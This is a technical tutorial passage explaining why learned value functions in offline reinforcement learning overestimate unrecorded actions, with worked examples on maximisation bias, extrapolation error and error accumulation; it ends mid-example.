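# Why value overestimation on out-of-distribution actions grows as offline datasets shrink and lose diversity

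## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what does a learned value function predict?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. Offline reinforcement learning, which has the older name batch reinforcement learning, trains the program on a fixed dataset of past experience without gathering more during training. Many offline methods train a neural network to predict how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, then favour the actions with the highest predictions. These predictions can be far too high for actions that the dataset does not contain, and the problem tends to get worse when the dataset is small or its actions are all alike.

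### States, actions and returns

Suppose a small robot moves around a tiled floor. Its state, s, is the tile it stands on, and its possible actions, a, are to move north, south, east or west. After each move it receives a numerical reward, r. The move that brings it onto its charging dock earns 10 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be deterministic (always east on this tile) or random (east 70% of the time, north 30%).

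The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the dock on its third move gets a discounted return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it needs five moves, the return is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56.

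A transition, written (s, a, r, s'), records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. An offline dataset is a collection of transitions. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the dataset, which could be a person, an old controller, a random number generator or a mixture of these.

### The Q-value and its training target

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the robot is three tiles west of the dock, with a wall to its north, and takes the shortest route after its first move. Moving east has a Q-value of 8.1. Moving north has a Q-value of 7.29, because the robot bumps into the wall and loses one step, and moving west has a Q-value of 6.56, because it loses two. With the Q-values for every tile, the robot could be steered without any planning by always taking the action with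 the highest Q-value.

Nobody has these numbers in advance, so the program has to estimate them. The best-known method is Q-learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, which takes in a state and puts out one estimate for each action. For every transition in the data, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

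y = r + γ max Q(s', a')

Here r is the recorded reward and s' is the recorded next state. The symbol a' stands for any action available in s', and the maximum runs over all of them. The designer sets γ. The reasoning behind the formula is that the return from here equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state onwards, and that the best return from the next state is the Q-value of the best action there. (This relation is the Bellman equation.)

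Suppose the dataset records a move east from the tile three steps from the dock. The reward is 0, and s' is the tile two steps away. The network currently estimates the values of the four actions in s' as 6.9 for north, 7.2 for south, 8.8 for east and 7.4 for west. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92, a little below the true 8.1.

Only r and s' in that calculation come from the data. The 8.8 is the network's estimate, and the action behind it need not be the one the behaviour policy took next, or even appear in the dataset. Training towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called bootstrapping. Mnih and colleagues point out that this distinguishes Q-learning from ordinary supervised learning, where the targets are fixed from the start. Many implementations compute the target with an older or slowly changing copy of the network, called a target network, which makes the target steadier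 but still an estimate. The exception is a transition that ends the episode, where the target is just r. In the robot's world, the data alone therefore determine the value of the final move onto the dock, and information about the dock reaches every other tile through a chain of estimates.

The finished network therefore predicts the return of a policy that takes the highest-scoring action at every step from s' onwards, a return that may never have been observed. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe such predictions as answers to "what if" questions, which they regard as unavoidable because a policy can only beat the recorded behaviour by doing something different.

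Reweighting whole recorded episodes by how likely the new policy would be to produce them gives an estimate of that policy's return without using estimated values in the target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks between the actions at random. If the new policy always picks the same action, only about one recorded episode in a million (2²⁰) agrees with it over 20 steps. The data needed grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Value functions avoid this exponential growth because the program learns them from single steps, which it can combine across episodes, but their guarantees hold only if the data cover the states and actions that the new policy visits.

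### When the actions are continuous

With four moves, finding the maximum means comparing four numbers. It is no harder in the Atari games that Mnih and colleagues used, which have between 4 and 18 joystick actions. It is harder for a robot arm, because the force on each joint can take any value in a range. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) note in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and three settings are too coarse for fine work. Searching the continuous range for the best action at every training step would be too slow.

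Their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), uses a second network instead. This network, the actor, takes in a state and puts out a single action, μ(s). The network that estimates Q-values is the critic. The target becomes

y = r + γ Q(s', μ(s'))

so the actor's choice stands where the maximum stood. Training alternates between the two networks. The critic moves towards its targets, and the actor shifts its output in whichever direction makes the critic's score rise. The actor is in effect an approximate maximiser, and it inherits the critic's mistakes. In the generic recipe that Levine and colleagues give, the actor's training step draws states from the stored data but ignores the actions recorded with them. All it has to go on is the critic's score.

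Offline experiments often use two later actor-critic methods that were designed for online use. TD3, introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target to limit overestimation. It also updates the actor less often than the critics. In SAC, introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the actor samples actions from a learned distribution and is rewarded for staying as random as the task allows.

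### Online and offline learning

Suppose the network's estimate for moving south from the tile two steps from the dock is 14 instead of 7.2. No policy can earn 14 on this floor, where the largest possible return is 10. The maximum over actions is now the estimate for south, so the target for the previous tile becomes 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, when the true value is 8.1.

An online learner corrects an overestimate by trying the overrated action. South has the highest score, so the robot goes south the next time it reaches that tile. It receives a reward of 0 and ends up three steps from the dock. If the estimates there are accurate, the new transition has a target of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and training lowers the estimate of 14 towards that target.

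In offline training, the robot never makes the move. If the dataset has no record of going south from that tile, no target applies to that state and action, so the Q-value of 14 changes only as a side effect of training on other transitions. But it is still used to compute the targets for neighbouring tiles. Extrapolation error is the error in a Q-value for a state and action that the data do not cover, and it can be positive or negative.

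Offline and online Q-learning differ in their data, not their equations. DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC all reuse past transitions stored in a replay buffer, and they can learn from actions that another policy chose. In online training, they keep adding new transitions to the buffer. Levine and colleagues make Q-learning offline by filling the buffer with the dataset beforehand and collecting no new transitions, though they note that this does not always work well.

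Interacting with the environment helps even when a policy is learned without Q-values. The same tutorial restates a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues about a policy that learns by imitating optimal actions. Suppose the policy errs at a rate ε on states like those in its training data, and episodes last H steps. If it learns only from recorded states, the best possible guarantee on its mistakes per episode grows as H²ε, because one error can carry it into unfamiliar states, where the rate ε no longer holds and further errors follow. The guarantee improves to Hε if the learner can run the policy and obtain the right actions for the states it reaches. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring a constant, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake per episode. The first bound is uninformative because it allows a mistake at every step.

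### Why learn offline, and why not just copy?

People accept these handicaps because online learning is often infeasible. Jiang and Xie observe that in medicine, education and recommendation, the environment is largely people. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and an online learner would make its early mistakes on real ones. But hospitals have treatment records, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and recommendation services have click histories. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two more examples, autonomous systems and online advertising, where live data are expensive or slow to collect.

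Robots can often learn by trial and error, but offline learning is attractive partly because it reuses past data and so requires less new practice. Levine and colleagues imagine a home robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. From those records, it could plausibly learn to make a soup with onions and carrots without any new practice.

An alternative to offline reinforcement learning is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to output the recorded action in each recorded state. It uses no rewards or Q-values, so it avoids value overestimation. But it reproduces bad decisions along with good ones, and its return is usually near the average of the data. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to achieve a higher return by combining the good parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching.

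In an experiment in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020), a random agent wandered through a small grid world with lava, and only 3.1% of its episodes earned a positive return. Behavioural cloning failed on these data. Critic-regularised regression, which also imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that a critic scores highly, did better than the best single episode in the dataset. Plain DQN also failed, so using Q-values does not guarantee success. According to more recent theory in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, no algorithm can reliably improve on the behaviour policy in a state that the best policy would visit but the behaviour policy never does.

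### The standard test suites

Most of the evidence on offline learning comes from simulations, because a simulator lets researchers run the trained policy and measure its reward. The two main families of tasks are Atari and MuJoCo. The Atari tasks are 1980s console games such as Pong and Breakout, in which the state is a stack of recent screen images and the actions are joystick moves. The MuJoCo tasks are named after a physics simulator. In the most common ones, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the policy sets the forces at the joints of a simple legged body, and the reward depends mainly on how well it moves forward.

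*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard collection of offline datasets, including four for each of these three bodies. The sizes below are for HalfCheetah in the original release.

| Dataset | What chose the actions | Transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random | a policy with random, untrained weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | one partly trained SAC policy | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | all the policies that training passed through on the way to the medium level | 101,000 |
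| medium-expert | an expert policy and a weaker policy, in equal parts | 2,000,000 |

Medium-replay has about a tenth as many transitions as medium, but they are probably more diverse because they come from many successive policies instead of one. A difference in results between the two datasets is therefore not enough to tell whether size or diversity is responsible.

D4RL results usually appear as a normalised score:

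score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches an expert. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the collection and lists reference returns for HalfCheetah of −280.18 (random) and 12,135.0 (expert). An average return of 5,000 therefore scores 100 × 5,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 42.5.

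This score is calculated from the policy's returns in rollouts (simulator runs after training), not from Q-values. A policy can score badly because its critic overestimated some actions, but also because the data contained no better actions or because training failed in some other way. Subtracting the return behind the score from the critic's estimate doesn't isolate overestimation either, because that return is undiscounted and Q-values are normally discounted. Measuring overestimation takes a separate comparison, but many offline studies report only the score. Fujimoto and colleagues made such a comparison for online training in 2018. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the discounted returns that the current policy obtained in 1,000 episodes.

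## Why does maximising a learned value function lead to actions the data never cover?

Suppose the robot is in a state with three possible actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The behaviour policy always took a₁ there, so the dataset has many records of a₁ and none of a₂ or a₃, but the network still estimates a value for all three. The values below are invented, and the setup follows a diagram in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021).

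| Action | In the dataset? | True Q-value | Estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | yes | 8.0 | 7.9 | −0.1 |
| a₂ | no | 6.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| a₃ | no | 5.0 | 9.5 | +4.5 |

The highest estimate belongs to a₃, so a policy that maximises the estimates takes a₃. It earns 5 where the prediction was 9.5, and a₁ would have earned 8. The estimate for a₂ is wrong too, but that error is harmless here because the maximum ignores low estimates. (If a₂ had a true value of 10, the low estimate would hide the best action from the policy. That would cost return without inflating any prediction.)

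The maximum selects the action with the highest sum of true value and error, so the action with the largest positive error isn't always selected. But training keeps pulling the estimate for a₁ towards targets that contain a recorded reward, and no target applies to a₂ or a₃. The large errors are therefore mostly on unrecorded actions, and the large positive ones tend to determine which action is selected.

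### How selection gives the error a sign

Extrapolation error can be positive or negative. Suppose different random starting weights had reversed the sign of all three errors in the table. The estimates would then be 8.1, 7.5 and 0.5, so the policy would take a₁, and the predicted value would be only 0.1 too high.

If the two sets of errors are equally likely, the error for each action averages zero, but the error for the selected action averages (4.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 2.3. Of this, 0.8 is the amount by which the highest estimate, which averages 8.8, exceeds the best true value of 8. The other 1.5 is the return that the policy loses on average by taking a₃ half the time. The 0.8 inflates training targets and the 1.5 lowers the reward in rollouts, so a study that measures only one can miss the other.

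The general rule is the maximisation bias. If Q̂ is an unbiased estimate of the true value Q, meaning that its errors average zero for each action, then

E[max Q̂(s, a)] ≥ max Q(s, a)

where E is the average over the random errors and both maxima run over the actions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes only a few lines. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, whichever action that is. On average, the estimate for the truly best action equals its true value. So the highest estimate is, on average, at least the best true value, and the selected action cannot be worth more than that.

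Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias in Q-learning. They worked out its size for a state where all n actions are equally good and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The target is then too high by an average of

γε(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bias is 0.54. With 100 actions it is 0.88. The bias shrinks as the gap in value between the best action and the others grows, and it disappears once the gap is so large that the error ranges no longer overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many actions are about equally good, than in board games, where few are. Controlling a robot's joints is probably closer to navigation, since a slightly different force usually leads to a similar return.

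They also trained a simulated robot with five actions to reach a goal worth a reward of 1. With one type of network, the learned values were often 10 or more above the correct ones, although no return could exceed 1. A gap that large requires repeated bootstrapping on estimates that are already too high, because a single maximum over errors of ordinary size can't produce it.

Thrun and Schwartz modelled the errors as random noise, but van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that the bias can arise without noise. They took ten actions with the same true value, which varied from state to state, and fitted a polynomial for each action to exact values at sampled states. The samples had gaps in a different place for each action. The maximum of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state. A more flexible polynomial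 passed through every sampled point but made larger errors in the gaps, and the overestimation increased. A large neural network trained on an offline dataset can similarly fit the recorded values closely and still be far off between them.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts found the same effect when comparing investments or projects. If a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, it should expect that project to be worth less than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three projects have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, which rises to 1.54 with ten projects.

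Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the result after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values of three projects are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the best project is chosen 73% of the time.

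Correlated errors also reduce the bias. In an example with two equally good options and perfectly correlated errors, the bias vanishes, because an error that raises both estimates equally gives neither an advantage. A neural network's estimates for different actions share weights, so they probably share some errors too. But the errors would have to be the same for every action to remove the bias entirely, and the polynomial experiment suggests that gaps in the data prevent this.

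*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) connects the management literature to Q-learning. In Smith and Winkler's examples, errors are typically the same size for every option, but with an offline dataset they are small for recorded actions and can be large for all others. This makes maximisation more likely to select an unrecorded action.

Suppose ten actions are equally good and the dataset contains only one of them. Suppose also that the value estimate for the recorded action is exact, while each of the other nine has an independent error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The recorded action has the highest estimate only if all nine errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. In the other 511 cases, the policy chooses an action outside the data, even though that action is no better. The recorded action is more likely to be chosen if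 it is truly better than the rest or if the errors are correlated.

### How an actor drifts away from the recorded actions

When actions are continuous, no dataset can contain every possible action. The actor searches the action space by gradient ascent, moving in small steps towards higher critic scores.

Suppose the action is a single force, a, between −1 and 1. In one state, all the recorded actions lie between 0 and 0.2. The true Q-value is 7 + 4a − 8a², which peaks at a = 0.25 and then falls. Over the narrow recorded range this curve is almost straight, and the critic has fitted it with the line 7 + 2.4a. The fit looks excellent, with an error of at most 0.08 on the recorded actions. If the actor starts at 0.1 and each update moves it by a tenth of the slope, or 0.24, it takes the following path:

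| Updates | Action a | Critic's estimate | True Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 7.24 | 7.32 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 7.82 | 7.44 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 8.39 | 6.63 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 8.97 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.40 | 3.00 |

The first update moves the action outside the recorded range and improves the policy, the kind of gain that makes offline reinforcement learning worth trying. Each later update raises the critic's estimate but lowers the true value, until the actor reaches the force limit. Nothing in the critic's score distinguishes the helpful update from the harmful ones, and the recorded actions affect the actor's updates only through the critic.

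The actor stays near the data if the critic's score happens to decrease outside the recorded range of actions. But with many states and several joints, there are many directions in which the actions can change, and gradient ascent follows those in which the score increases.

In their 2018 paper on TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a small policy update that follows the critic's score leads to overestimation. They compared this update with a hypothetical one that follows the true Q-value. The critic scores the actual policy at least as high as the hypothetical one, even though its true value is no higher. So unless the critic underestimates the hypothetical policy on average, it overestimates the actual one. The bias from one update may be tiny, but the policy then supplies the actions for the next round of targets, which creates a feedback loop.

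### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and attributed the error to three related causes.

Actions a₂ and a₃ are cases of absent data, meaning the dataset has no record of them in that state. Their value estimates depend on whatever similar data exist and on how the network generalises from those data. Without enough data nearby, the estimates can be arbitrarily bad.

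Model bias arises when the environment is random and the dataset contains too few outcomes to represent that randomness. Suppose an action makes the robot slip one time in ten, and the dataset records the action three times. There is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the records includes a slip, and then the learned values will not account for slipping.

Training mismatch can occur even when the data are sufficient. The algorithm draws transitions at random from the dataset, so common actions influence the network most. If 990 of the 1,000 transitions around some state are moves east and 10 are moves south, the moves south get only 1% of the training weight. A policy that always goes south there relies on the value estimate that received the least training. Giving rare transitions more weight helps only if the dataset contains them.

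Model bias and training mismatch can thus also affect actions that appear only rarely in the dataset. For problems small enough to store the Q-values in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues describe the combined effect exactly. Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the correct values for a different environment, in which the recorded frequencies replace the true transition probabilities. In that environment, any unrecorded state-action pair ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial Q-value. If the real environment is deterministic, one record of each transition is enough to make the values exact for any policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. The estimate for any other policy includes an arbitrary initial Q-value.

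### The Hopper experiment

The same 2019 paper tested how much this matters in practice by training DDPG offline on Hopper, the simulated one-legged body. Each of the three datasets held one million transitions by the end of training. In every case, one DDPG agent collected the data, and a second, with random starting weights, learned from them without acting in the environment.

| Dataset | How the other agent produced it | Return of the offline agent | Its value estimates |
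| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final buffer | Trained for one million steps with strong random noise (scale 0.5) on its actions; all transitions kept | Much lower than the collecting agent's | Highly unstable |
| Shared buffer | Trained with ordinary noise (scale 0.1) while the offline agent learned from the same growing buffer | Lower than the collecting agent's in every trial | Diverged; the collecting agent's stayed stable |
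| Expert data | Finished its training first, then collected one million transitions | Failed to learn | Diverged rapidly |

The experiment used five random seeds. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers ran the current policy for ten episodes without noise to measure its return. To check the value estimates, they started from 100 state-action pairs in the buffer, followed the current policy to the end of the episode and computed the discounted return. This let them measure overestimation directly instead of inferring it from poor returns.

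The failure on the final buffer is surprising because the strong noise was meant to produce varied data with good coverage. But the shared buffer is the most informative case, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, and the data were good enough for one of them to learn from. The collecting agent could correct its overestimates by acting on them. The offline agent started from different weights and overrated different actions, which neither agent tried.

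Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the shared-buffer test on 57 Atari games, with one active and one passive agent. They used Double DQN (van Hasselt and colleagues), which limits the maximisation bias by choosing the action with one network and scoring it with another. The passive agent still generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. When the passive agent collected 10–20% of its training data itself, the performance gap narrowed substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. This fits the explanation that the passive agent does worse because it can't test its own choices.

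The results of Ostrovski and colleagues also show that a policy can fail without very large overestimates. It can go wrong as soon as a bad action's estimated value is slightly higher than a good one's. They saw strong and growing overestimation in only about 12 of the 57 games. They also trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets. Its values were then no higher than the active agent's, but it still failed in all but the easiest games.

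### Why expert data failed too

Even a million transitions from a skilled agent can be hard to learn from, because an expert rarely makes mistakes and the dataset therefore has few examples of bad actions and their consequences. The critic learns that the expert's actions lead to high returns, but the data contain almost no evidence that other actions lead to lower ones. If the critic generalises the high values to nearby actions and rates some of them slightly above the expert's, the actor shifts towards them. In the Hopper experiment, the agent quickly began choosing actions that the expert would not have chosen.

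An example by Fujimoto and colleagues shows the mechanism without a neural network. It has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The best policy alternates between a₁ in s₀ and a₀ in s₁, and the dataset contains exactly those two transitions. The learning method estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded examples of that action, giving more weight to those from similar states. Since the dataset has only one example of each action, the method has to use that example to estimate the action's value in both states.

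For γ = 0.9, the method correctly values a₁ in s₀ at 1 / (1 − γ²) = 5.26 and a₀ in s₁ at 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. But it also assigns 5.26 to a₁ in s₁, a state-action pair missing from the dataset. The true value of that pair cannot exceed 4.74, because the action earns nothing immediately and its later rewards are discounted. The policy therefore prefers a₁ in both states and abandons the best behaviour, even though the dataset contains only that behaviour and the estimates for both recorded transitions are exact.

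Two other results from the 2019 paper support this account. Behavioural cloning did best of all the methods on the expert data, so the data contained what a good policy needed, and the trouble came from maximising Q-values. The paper also proposes batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps the policy's actions within a set distance of actions similar to those in the data. Increasing that distance on the expert data lowered returns and made the value estimates less stable.

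Data from a poor policy can work better if the problem is small. DDPG learned two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from just 5,000 steps of random actions. Those tasks have few enough dimensions for random actions to cover them. They differ too much from Hopper in difficulty for a close comparison, but the results show that DDPG can learn from data that another policy collected in at least some cases.

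### The TD3 rerun

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether the Hopper failure was general. They noted that the 2019 experiments had tested DDPG but not newer algorithms such as TD3 and SAC. They repeated the final-buffer test on three MuJoCo tasks. As in the original test, each DDPG agent trained for one million steps with noise of scale 0.5, and the dataset included every transition. They trained 15 agents and used the data from the best five.

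Offline DDPG again did poorly. Offline TD3 clearly beat both offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data, and roughly matched batch-constrained Q-learning, which was designed for offline use. Agarwal and colleagues kept the published settings except for TD3's learning rate, which they set to 0.0005. They concluded that extrapolation error may explain failure on diverse data "for only weak exploitation agents such as DDPG".

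TD3's use of two critics is a plausible reason for the difference. In the three-action example, suppose a second critic with different starting weights values a₃ at 6. Taking the lower of the two estimates reduces a₃'s value from 9.5 to 6, so a₁ again has the highest value. The minimum is too high only if both critics overestimate. As Fujimoto and colleagues noted when they introduced TD3, taking the minimum also gives higher values to states where the estimates vary little, since the expected minimum of several noisy estimates falls as the noise grows. Both critics can still make the same error because they learn from the same data with the same targets. The rerun did not test TD3's components separately, so it does not show how much the second critic contributed.

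The rerun refutes the 2019 paper's broadest claim, that standard off-policy algorithms cannot learn from a fixed dataset unless it resembles the current policy's behaviour. TD3, a standard algorithm with no offline correction, learned well. Dataset size cannot explain the difference between TD3 and DDPG, since both had the same million transitions.

The rerun does not show that extrapolation error is harmless. It covered only the final buffer, which is more varied than the shared buffer or the expert data. It reported returns without comparing the critic's estimates with true values, so TD3 may have overestimated some actions and still performed well. The collecting agent was also a fairly weak baseline, because its score was the average return over all episodes in the dataset, including those from early in its training, and it acted with noise while the offline agents did not.

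Experiments on Atari led to the same disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues trained QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of just the average, on 50 million transitions per game from the whole training history of a DQN agent. It beat the fully trained DQN agent on most games. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) had already responded to an early version of that work, using 10 million transitions from a single partly trained policy. On that dataset, standard algorithms generally did worse than the policy that had supplied the data. Because the second dataset was smaller and also came from one policy instead of many, we can't tell from these results whether size or diversity made the difference.

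## How does one wrong estimate spread and grow during training?

In the robot example, the estimate of 14 for moving south raised the target for the tile three steps from the dock to 12.6, which is 4.5 above the true value. Once the network fits that target, the tile four steps away gets a target of 0.9 × 12.6 = 11.34, which is 4.05 too high. The error from a single wrong estimate shrinks by a factor of γ with each further tile it reaches. Real training is worse because each round of updates adds new errors to the ones it passes on.

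### Adding up the errors

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, expressed this accumulation as a recursion. Let Q* be the true Q-values of the best policy and Qₖ the estimates after round k of training. Let TQ stand for the Q-learning targets computed from a set of estimates Q, averaged over the possible next states. Two errors matter:

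- the total error, ζₖ(s, a) = |Qₖ(s, a) − Q*(s, a)|
- the Bellman error, δₖ(s, a) = |Qₖ(s, a) − TQₖ₋₁(s, a)|, which is how far the network misses its own target in round k.

The true values satisfy Q* = TQ*, so adding and subtracting the target gives

Qₖ − Q* = (Qₖ − TQₖ₋₁) + (TQₖ₋₁ − TQ*)

The first bracket has size δₖ. In the second, the rewards cancel, which leaves γ times the difference between two maxima in the next state. Two maxima can't differ by more than the estimates and true values differ at the worst action. Therefore

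ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ E[max ζₖ₋₁(s', a')]

where the maximum runs over the actions a' and E is the average over next states. (Kumar and colleagues print the maximum and the average in the opposite order, which makes no difference if each action has only one possible next state.)

Suppose the initial estimates are perfect, every round adds a Bellman error of 1 everywhere, and γ = 0.99. The bound is 1 after the first round, 1.99 after the second and 2.97 after the third. It reaches 63 after 100 rounds and 99 after 500, and it approaches

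1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 100

With γ = 0.9 the limit would be 10. In a task that gives a reward of at most 1 per step, the largest possible discounted return with γ = 0.99 is also 100. So a fitting error the size of one step's reward can produce a value error as large as any true value in the task.

This bound describes the worst case and ignores the sign of the errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) derives a similar bound that also ignores sign, but adds that the bootstrapped part tends to be too high when the policy is trained to improve on the data, as one would expect when actions are chosen for having the highest estimated value.

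Errors at individual steps add up to a much larger total when they have the same sign. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for the total in a chain of steps without discounting. The residual at each step is the estimate there minus the sum of the reward and the next estimate. If the final value is exact, the error at the start equals the sum of the residuals along the chain. In a 500-step episode where every residual is 0.1 in size, the first estimate is 50 too high if all the residuals are positive. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 2.2. The mean squared training loss is 0.01 in both cases, so a low loss doesn't guarantee accurate values.

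Errors can accumulate even when the dataset covers every action. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a "combination lock" of 256 to 4,096 states in a row, where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained DQN offline on data with uniform coverage, using either the usual one-step target or a target that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses an estimate. Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's Q-values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the episode. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little. Because the comparison measures distance from the true values, it is evidence that errors accumulate, but not specifically that they are overestimates.

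Longer targets reduce how much error accumulates because the errors pass through fewer estimates. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), a target that spans h steps changes the accumulation factor from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). For γ = 0.99 and h = 5, the factor falls from 100 to about 20. However, the recorded actions within those h steps then influence the estimate, even where the new policy would choose differently.

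### Errors that move into well-covered states

Kumar and colleagues also used a small gridworld to show where errors spread. The task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom-right with a little random exploration, so the data cover some squares and moves well and others hardly at all. The researchers ran Q-learning in three ways and mapped the error for every action in every square.

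With ordinary targets, which take the maximum over all actions, large errors spread from poorly covered regions into well-covered ones. Good data about a square did not keep its estimates accurate, because their targets depended on estimates for other squares.

When the targets followed the behaviour policy's own actions, errors spread less, but the values were then those of a policy that goes to the wrong corner. Taking the maximum only over actions that the behaviour policy chooses with reasonable probability worked best. It kept the errors mostly within the poorly covered region and only slightly reduced the quality of the policy. The maps show how errors spread but not how many are overestimates, because they plot only the size of each error.

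### Why the sum is finite but real estimates diverge

In the example with γ = 0.99, the error cannot exceed 100. But when Kumar and colleagues trained SAC offline on expert data for HalfCheetah, the Q-values became very large while the policy's returns were negative. *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019) describes some of these runs as diverging and another as failing to reach the correct values.

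The limit of 100 holds only if the Bellman error stays at 1. Training reduces the Bellman error on recorded state-action pairs, but nothing limits it on other pairs, where it can grow along with the estimates. If the Bellman error is always 2% of the largest current estimation error, each round multiplies the bound by 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01, and 1,000 rounds multiply it by about 21,000.

A table of Q-values can't produce this growth. Unrecorded state-action pairs keep their initial values, so those values and the rewards limit how high any estimate can go. In a neural network, training on a recorded pair also changes the estimates for unrecorded ones. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that bias in the targets can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Some of this bias remains however much data is collected, because the network cannot represent the targets.

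### Self-excitation

In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) traced unlimited growth in value estimates to the way the network generalises. An update that raises a prediction towards its target also raises the estimate inside the target. If the target rises more than the prediction, the gap between them widens and the next update is larger, which widens the gap further. They call this self-excitation.

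The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one input changes the network's output for another. For inputs x and x', it is

G(x, x') = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x')

where the gradient ∇Q(x) lists how much the output for x would change per unit change in each weight. If the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction, the kernel is large, and a small update that raises one estimate also raises the other. If the kernel is zero, the second estimate stays where it was.

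A critic with only two weights can produce the loop. Suppose its estimate depends only on the action, Q(a) = b + wa, with a between −1 and 1. Its kernel is G(a, a') = 1 + aa'. The dataset contains one transition, with action a = 0.1. Every reward in the environment is 0, so every true Q-value is 0. Training starts from b = 0 and w = 1. The estimate is highest at a = 1, so the target is γQ(1).

Let g be the gap between target and prediction, and η the learning rate. One update raises the prediction by ηg × G(0.1, 0.1) = 1.01ηg. It also raises Q(1) by ηg × G(1, 0.1) = 1.1ηg, and the target rises by γ times as much. With γ = 0.9 the target rises by 0.99ηg, slightly less than the prediction, so the gap closes. With γ = 0.99 it rises by 1.089ηg, and the gap widens. For η = 0.1, the numbers develop as follows:

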